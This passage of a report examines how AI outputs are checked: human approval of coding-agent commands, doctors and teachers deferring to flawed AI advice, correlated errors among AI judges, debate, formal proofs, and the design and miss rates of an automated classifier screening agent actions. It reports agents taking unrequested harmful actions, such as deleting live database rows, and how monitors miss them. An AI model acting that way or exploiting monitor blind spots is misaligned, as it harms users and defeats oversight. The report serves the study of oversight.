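Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents to see which controls they described clearly. Forty showed how agents used tools, and 37 showed how a system recorded what the agent did. Only six made clear where someone could step in, two explained how to recover from a mistake, and one explained how to challenge an action. A detailed record of an agent's action is little use to a person who has no way to challenge it. The sample was not representative, and companies may have controls they do not publish.

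In open source, the contributor can do much of the checking before submitting. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners and found that most did not reject AI-written code on principle. They were willing to review it if the contributor had kept the change small, explained and tested it, and would answer questions and maintain it afterwards. When a contributor does none of this, the reviewer has to work out what the code is for before judging its quality.

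### Limits, disclosure and screening

Curl tried to control the number of vulnerability reports it received by accepting none in July 2026. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes immediate relief among the maintainers, who caught up on neglected work, and says that no emergency arose, although it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. The backlog that the team feared did not appear. Seven reports came in during the first week after reopening, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly email of August 8, 2026. By October the maintainers were overloaded again.

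The curl project then limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. From 26 October, it also made reports of low and medium severity public so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that each report will take as much work as before and that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws. Curl's users therefore bear some of the added risk. Both changes are too recent to judge.

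LWN reported that curl's form requiring people to say whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders did little because they could open new accounts. Banning all AI-assisted reports would now be self-defeating, since Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) says that all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months involved AI to some extent, and that many identify real problems.

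Elsewhere the evidence on disclosure is mixed. Contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in only 14 percent of the pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample, but the sample consists of contributions that maintainers disliked, so disclosure is probably more common in general. Rahman and colleagues cite research that links explicit AI policies to more disclosure and fuller discussion during review. But projects choose whether to adopt a policy, and those that do may already have more conscientious contributors.

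Automated screening is popular for simple faults. In Afroz and colleagues' survey of 229 open-source practitioners, 73 percent said they were likely to tighten automatic tests and 48 percent said they were likely to use AI reviewers as a first filter. The survey did not measure the results of these practices.

Xu and colleagues studied one such filter, GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on a pull request before a person decides whether to merge it. They compared 689 maintainers who used it with 1,902 who did not, between March 2024 and February 2026. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10 percent more pull requests, with about 14 percent more review comments on each. Submissions from people surged in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from automated accounts kept rising.

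Pull requests from people merged slightly faster with an AI review, but those from automated accounts took longer. Xu and colleagues think quick, predictable feedback encourages people to submit more. However, maintainers chose whether to use the AI reviewer, and those who expected more submissions may have been more likely to adopt it. Some of the extra submissions might therefore have arrived anyway.

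## How well do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Submission limits and automatic filters reduce the number of AI outputs that people must review, but reviewers still have to find the errors in the rest. Two rates measure how well they do this: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer detects, and the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose a referee receives 100 draft rulings, ten of them wrong. If the referee corrects six of the ten but wrongly changes nine of the 90 correct ones, the catch rate is 60 percent and the false override rate is 10 percent. With four errors missed and nine introduced, the office ends up with 13 wrong rulings instead of ten.

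Automation bias, anchoring and approval fatigue all lower the catch rate. Automation bias is undue deference to a machine, and researchers first described it in aviation, according to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Anchoring is the tendency to favour the first answer one sees, so a doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis before forming an opinion is more likely to agree with it. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from approving many requests in a row. It builds up over a session, whereas automation bias can affect a reviewer on the first case of the day.

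### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents often ask for the user's permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this safeguard with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

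Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command they were shown. A separate AI classifier that screens each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. People stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, as approval fatigue would predict. The classifier did equally well however long the session lasted.

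People added very little to the automated check. They stopped six of the 116 commands that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6 percent of commands instead of 89.0. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

The setting was artificial: testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read each request than a developer whose agent is working on a live customer database. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default for many customers and promotes it as a way to get more work done. It does not report how often the check blocks safe commands or how often testers refused them. The company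 still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Anthropic also found that, in real use, Claude Code users reject 3 percent of single permission requests but 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The company thinks many people approve requests by reflex. That is plausible, but the 3 percent figure doesn't prove it, because a perfectly attentive user would also reject only 3 percent if the other requests were acceptable. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they caught an error. Still, the gap suggests that users engage more with plans, where they have a real choice to make, than with repeated requests to run commands. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission requests switched off.

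### What agents demand of their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that inattention is a predictable result of supervising an AI agent. Someone using an agent has to supervise it while doing their own work. At each approval request, they have to judge the action as an expert would, foresee its side effects, and remember the agent's plan and what it has already done. The evidence they need is spread across a long, fast stream of reasoning text, tool calls and intermediate results, some of which may change or disappear.

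Suppose an agent asks the user for permission to delete a folder. Deleting it may be harmless if the agent copied the files elsewhere forty steps earlier, and disastrous if that copy failed, but the user can't tell which from the request alone.

Reviewers cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an AI agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time and often give the right answer, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests are incomplete.

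Careless approval could also affect later systems. If a developer treats user approval as a sign of success when training an agent, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Future agents may then produce more of them, making careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop but do not measure it.

One objection is that people will adapt to reviewing agents, as they did to using search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the plan is under way. This difference explains why reviewing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that practice won't help. They partly accept another objection, that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. But an explanation can be wrong or can itself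 anchor the reviewer's judgement, and a clearer display doesn't prevent fatigue during a long session.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments can compare a reviewer's decision with a known right answer. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

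Doctors who received error-free AI advice averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the other three cases, it lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether doctors with a flawed AI did worse than they would have without AI.

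The evidence on whether experience protects doctors is mixed. A letter in NEJM AI points out that doctors with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable than younger colleagues in this trial, according to LaPresse's *AI in medicina* (2026), but dividing 44 doctors by experience leaves small groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave substantial but incomplete protection. Its 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

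Results also differ widely between studies. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 experiment in which 225 doctors read written cases about critically ill neurological patients. When the researchers steered the AI advice towards a harmful choice, doctors made a harmful decision 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent when they did not. Only two doctors detected the manipulation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study in which an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Doctors' accuracy held steady, while laypeople's fell by about 21 percent. The tasks were different, and deliberately misleading advice may be harder to detect than an ordinary mistake, so a catch rate measured on one kind of error may be a poor guide to the rate for another.

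Hospitals also rely on doctors to notice when an AI system that used to work starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system was 96 percent accurate, but set its accuracy at 90 percent for the first ten recordings and then lowered it to 60, 50 and finally zero percent.

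In the first block, participants classified 81.5 percent of the recordings correctly, so they would have done better by accepting every AI answer. In the last block, the AI was wrong about every recording, and participants caught 58.3 percent of its errors. Guessing would have caught 50 percent. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so.

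Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's, a technique called cognitive forcing that is meant to prevent anchoring. It did not improve their performance overall. In the last block, they caught 52 percent of the errors, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided answers remained about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, so some gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system.

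A real malfunction might look quite different, because few systems fall from 90 percent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture in the last block. The participants could not examine a patient or consult a medical history, which might have helped them. But they also had none of the interruptions and time pressure of a hospital ward.

Reviewers may miss AI errors even when they get clear feedback. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had doctors treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into high and low sensitivity to a medicine. The treatment results were enough to show that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the doctors struggled to learn this.

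Warnings about particular cases seem more promising. In Qazi and colleagues' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

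The researchers call this a behavioural nudge, but the rating for each case was an average from three other AI models, so it gave doctors new information as well as a reason to be careful. The trial cannot separate these two effects. The overall score also combines results for sound and flawed advice, so it does not show whether the warnings made doctors reject some good recommendations.

### Teachers who could see the right answer

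A doctor may miss an error because the case is difficult. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed most of that difficulty by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with each of its five answers marked correct or incorrect. The exercise already had a grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a human colleague or an AI grader. This grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the student deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was right and the student deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

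The teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points away from the deserved grade when the harsh grade supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.59 points away when it supposedly came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22 percent. For the lenient grade, the label made no statistically significant difference. The teachers therefore deferred more to the AI only when its mistake harmed the student, a pattern that would be hidden in a single catch rate averaged across harsh and lenient grades.

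Most of the shortfall had nothing to do with AI, because it also appeared among teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague's harsh grade. They were still well over a point out, even though the right answer was easy to work out from the list. Some may have disagreed about how to mark the exercise, but others probably stayed close to the original 5 because it was already there. The extra deference to AI was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between some of these groups are uncertain.

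### When does review reduce errors?

These experiments mostly measure what happens when the AI is wrong. Whether review is worthwhile also depends on what reviewers do when it is right. Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false override rate, and assume that a reviewer who catches an error corrects it. Review removes a share $e \cdot c$ of errors and adds a share $(1-e) \cdot f$ of new ones. If all errors cost the same, review therefore reduces errors only if

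$$e \cdot c > (1-e) \cdot f$$

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2 percent of them wrong, giving 200 errors and 9,800 correct decisions. Reviewers who correct half of the errors remove 100. If they also wrongly override 1 percent of the correct decisions, they add 98 errors, so the total falls only from 200 to 198. If they wrongly override 3 percent, they add 294 errors and the total rises to 394.

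The table gives the highest false override rate at which review breaks even. The last column uses a catch rate of 14 percent, close to that of Anthropic's testers.

| AI error rate | Wrong outputs per 10,000 | Highest false override rate if reviewers catch 50% | Highest false override rate if reviewers catch 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 200 | 1.0% | 0.29% |
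| 0.2% | 20 | 0.10% | 0.03% |

As an AI system improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that they could wrongly change. A reviewer who improves a mediocre system's results can therefore make a good system's results worse, even if the reviewer's skill hasn't declined.

In the first block of the heartbeat trial, for example, the AI was right 90 percent of the time and the participants 81.5 percent. To score that low, participants must have overridden about 9.5 percent of the AI's correct answers even if they missed all its errors, and about 21 percent if they caught them all.

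Reviewers can accept too many wrong AI answers and reject too many right ones on the same task. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident about their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of AI might therefore lead them to catch more errors but also to override more correct answers.

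### Could doctors make strong medical AI worse?

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that doctors who correct a strong medical AI are likely to make its decisions worse. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They say generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests, and that the gap will probably widen. Two co-authors have a financial interest in the subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

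Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results where people did better than AI, but made them worse than those of AI alone where AI did better. The article also cites research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which appears in about 75 percent of studies on the topic and is strongest among highly trained experts.

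Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that an autonomous system called MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8 percent of 311 simulated cases, compared with 78.1 percent for doctors. If doctors reviewing MIRA's diagnoses corrected half of its mistakes, they would improve its accuracy only if they also changed fewer than about 7 percent of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones. That may be difficult for doctors who are wrong more often than the system, because they will often disagree with it when it is right.

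However, simulated cases may understate the AI's error rate. The physician Vinay Prasad points out that experts have selected, checked and edited the cases in such studies, whereas real patients leave things out and contradict themselves. He adds that AMIE, a Google diagnostic system, beat doctors in text simulations but scored only 56 percent on a hundred real patients. If a system were wrong 44 percent of the time, doctors who corrected half of its errors could wrongly change up to 39 percent of its correct answers and still reduce the total number of errors. But most of the studies that Emanuel and colleagues cite did not account for newer reasoning models, which may make fewer errors.

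A better diagnosis does not always leave the patient better off. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. This weakens any case for autonomous AI that rests on diagnostic scores. It also weakens the evidence against human review, since a doctor who lowers a diagnostic score may not have harmed the patient.

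The results also depend on whether doctors using AI are compared with doctors alone or with AI alone. The Hindustan Times article, by a hospital doctor, describes an analysis of 52 studies in which doctors using AI did seven percentage points better than doctors working alone, although fewer than half of the teams beat both the doctor and the AI. A hospital that cannot legally let AI decide alone may still benefit from giving it to doctors. The American Medical Association has a broader objection to replacing doctors. Its chief executive, John Whyte, questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

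The most important reply is that errors are not all equally serious. KevinMD's *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* (2026), which a doctor wrote two months before the JAMA essay, warns against scoring medical AI as if they were. Overlooking a pregnancy or failing to adjust a drug for severe kidney disease can be catastrophic, while an unnecessary blood test usually is not.

Human review can increase the number of errors and still reduce the total harm. In the earlier example, the system gets 200 of 10,000 decisions wrong. If ten of those errors are severe and cause 100 units of harm each, while each ordinary error or wrong override causes one, the total without review is 1,190 units. Reviewers who catch half of both kinds of error and wrongly override 3 percent of the correct outputs leave 95 ordinary errors and five severe ones, and add 294 new errors. This nearly doubles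 the number of errors, to 394, but reduces the harm by about a quarter, to 889 units.

That result depends on catching the severe errors. If the same reviewers catch only one of the ten, the total rises to 1,289 units, which is worse than having no review. They need to catch about two in ten to do as well as no review. Mitchell and colleagues argue that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events and situations requiring deep familiarity, partly because relying on it may erode their skills. So the severity of rare errors is a good reason to want a safeguard, but it doesn't show that a human reviewer is an effective one.

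The medical trials are of little help with this question because their designers planted errors in a large share of cases. Anthropic's test is more relevant. Its testers faced a single dangerous command in a session of mostly routine requests, and 13.6 percent of them stopped it. At that catch rate for severe errors, review in the example would do slightly more harm than good. Doctors treating patients might do much better than paid testers with nothing at stake, but to find out, a hospital would have to measure their catch rate for severe errors separately.

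## Can AI systems check one another?

If human reviewers catch few errors and tire quickly, AI systems could do the checking instead. An AI checker can read every output instead of a sample, and it works as well on the thousandth case as on the first. But it may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. If an office uses 1,000 instances of one model to check each draft ruling, and that model misapplies a rule about seasonal work, nearly all of the instances may approve the same bad drafts.

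### Counting independent opinions

Statisticians describe this overlap with an error correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 when judges' errors are independent and 1 when they always fall on the same cases. If $n$ equally accurate judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 instances and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent judges is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. Adding more instances barely helps, because this number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which here is 3.33. It describes how far chance errors average out across the panel. How often a majority vote is right also depends on how accurate each judge is.

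Correlation also weakens a second check. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 1 percent of the time. In general, if each has a miss rate of $p$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If the two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, both would miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7 percent, of wrong rulings. Out of 1,000 wrong rulings, 37 would get past both checkers, compared with ten if their errors were independent. The second checker is still worth having, since one checker alone would let 100 through.

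One advantage of shared faults is that a single correction can reach every instance. In Claude Code's automatic mode, one classifier screens the actions of every user's agents. One round of changes by Anthropic cut that classifier's miss rate from 12 to 7 percent in an outside test with simulated attacks. But a change can also spread a new fault. On the test cases Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier missed about 2 percent of the attacks the old one had caught.

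### Do different models make different mistakes?

An institution could try to reduce the correlation between models' errors by using models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the benefit is limited. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from choosing at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models that had no company or design in common.

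*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, among 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, after adjusting for each model's accuracy. Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice tests, and the models they tested are now old.

More recently, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of AI judges directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9 percent of cases.

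Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible. By the same measure, people answering the questions were more independent than the models, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. They had to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs where the right choice was known.

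| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from competing companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two checkers with that correlation, each missing 10 percent of errors, would both miss about 6 percent. Adding more independent models to a panel helps only if they are accurate enough. Adding the five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised its accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, but a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better. On a second test, about safety, the leading models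 did much worse, and the mixed panel beat the panel of three by 71.3 to 68.0 percent.

Hard cases seem to explain little of why AI judges fail together, so better models may not solve the problem. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, which they estimated from the open-weight models' results, the correlation between leading models hardly changed on the main test. Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Neither study establishes the cause of these shared failures.

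AI models that make similar judgements can also reject the same person repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and careful recruiters would have rejected them too. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has little chance of finding an employer whose model rates the CV differently.

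### Screening an agent's actions

Claude Code's automatic mode uses a classifier, a model that sorts each proposed action into allowed or blocked, in place of most requests for the user's permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an action passes through it:

1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through the project's version history.
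2. Most other actions go to a fast filter, which gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, a slower check goes through the same information and reasons about whether the user authorised the action.
4. If the slower check also objects, the software blocks the action and tells the agent to find a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person decides.

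The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations of them. The engineers removed the explanations so that an agent could not persuade the classifier to approve something. This leaves one less way for an agent's mistake to affect the classifier, but both are Claude models and may still miss the same problems.

The company tested the process on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, while the full process blocked only 0.4 percent. At a company whose agents take 20,000 harmless actions a day, the full process would wrongly block about 80 of them. A wrong block usually leads to just one retry, so more of these mistakes are tolerable from a classifier than from a benefits referee who changes correct rulings.

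The full process raised fewer false alarms than the fast filter but missed more real violations. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for the fast filter. With so few cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent, because what it could read did not fully convey what the user meant. For example, if a user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

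Anthropic also compared automatic mode with manual approval in real use. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, rating how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of automatic sessions.

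These percentages describe flagged sessions, so neither is the rate of harm in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work. The grader is itself a model, and if it shares a blind spot with the classifier, it will miss the same harmful actions and automatic mode will seem safer than it is. Still, the result is consistent with the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the screening software blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

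Anthropic says the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action by hand. But few users seem to do that, so the classifier still has a large role.

### Graders, critics and debate

An AI grader has a broader task than a classifier. It receives a question and an answer, sometimes with a marking guide, and returns a score or a verdict. If nobody supplies the correct answer, the grader has to rely on what it learned in training, so it will approve a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake.

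Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because a grader gives no credit for a correct answer that it judges to be wrong, much as doctors might wrongly override a better diagnostic AI. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

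A critic can help by giving the grader reasons to doubt an answer. In debate, one model proposes an answer, another argues about whether it is right, and a weaker model or a person judges. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone can recognise it once another model points it out.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether adding a critic helps a judge assess a proposer's answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can verify. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer defending its own answer. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers, but made no difference in the other two.

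The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where the critic did not help, it was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less itself once it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In this experiment, debate could be made cheaper by stopping after one critique, which gave almost all the benefit, since further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

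People may gain more from debate than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before a debate and 57.6 percent after it. Hearing a single expert argue for one answer did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Even after a debate, people were wrong more than 40 percent of the time, so debate can inform a reviewer but is not a dependable check.

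Debate may not be the best format for every judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing against each other. The weakest judge did 6.3 percent better with this method than with debate, but the stronger judges did slightly worse. Both methods depend on the models disagreeing. If both models make the same error, they will agree on the wrong answer, and the judge will have more reason to believe it.

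AI critics can also produce more objections than people can confirm. By October 2026, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible software vulnerabilities but had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

### Machine-checked proof

Formal proof largely avoids the problem of shared errors, because the final check does not depend on a language model. Once someone has stated the property a program must have, an AI model can write the proof, and a conventional proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does not matter if the model hallucinates, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is also small enough for people to verify.

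Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large project of this kind that the company carried out with Theorem, a verification firm. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), but nobody has to read them because a proof checker called Rocq verified them.

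The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Such tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since there are about $10^{24}$ inputs of ten bytes alone. Claude turned the tests into formal statements about every input up to a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the statements cover 239 test programs, each of which will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

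Trying to prove this exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, according to РБК-Украина's Russian-language news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Claude fixed bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

### What a proof leaves for people to judge

Claude's proofs rule out a dangerous class of faults in the libraries, but they do not establish that the libraries work as intended. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy the property Claude proved, because it would never crash. The seL4 project, which maintains a formally verified operating-system kernel, warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

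Even when software checks a mathematical proof, people have to check that the code states the problem correctly. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 175,000 files of code for the proof checker Lean. Experts still had to confirm that the code stated the hypothesis correctly, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explained. Two organisations reviewed the code and announced on 21 November 2026 that they were confident the proof was correct, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*.

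Mathematicians already agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, but software rarely comes with an agreed statement of what it should do. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using it.

Reading the formal statements takes work, though much less than reading the proofs. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to verify one of its protocols. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a mistake in the definitions everyone was taking on trust had weakened one of the theorems. The company found most such problems only after it built a tool that made the statements easier to review.

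People also have to confirm that the proof describes the system that runs. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and outside collaborators, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply. It exists as a paper, a formal protocol and working code, but its developers do not promise that the three match, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes ran many test inputs through a verified file-compression program. The proved code had no memory faults, but the Lean software it ran on did. The proofs for the 123 libraries have a similar limit, since they cover only single-threaded programs in a simplified model of a processor and Linux.

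AI models can try to infer the rule that software is meant to follow, with mixed success. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known bugs in which software broke such a rule. Claude Mythos 5's code review found 11 of the bugs when it had to infer the rule from the code, and 20 when researchers supplied the rule. The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 without help. Some models could recall many of the older bugs from their training, so the scores may overstate their ability.

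Correlated errors can therefore return when a model writes the specification. If the same model writes a program and the property it must satisfy, one misunderstanding can appear in both, and the proof will still succeed. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying and modelling what the software should do. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company that sells this expertise, but the bug test supports their argument.

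### Which checks can replace human review?

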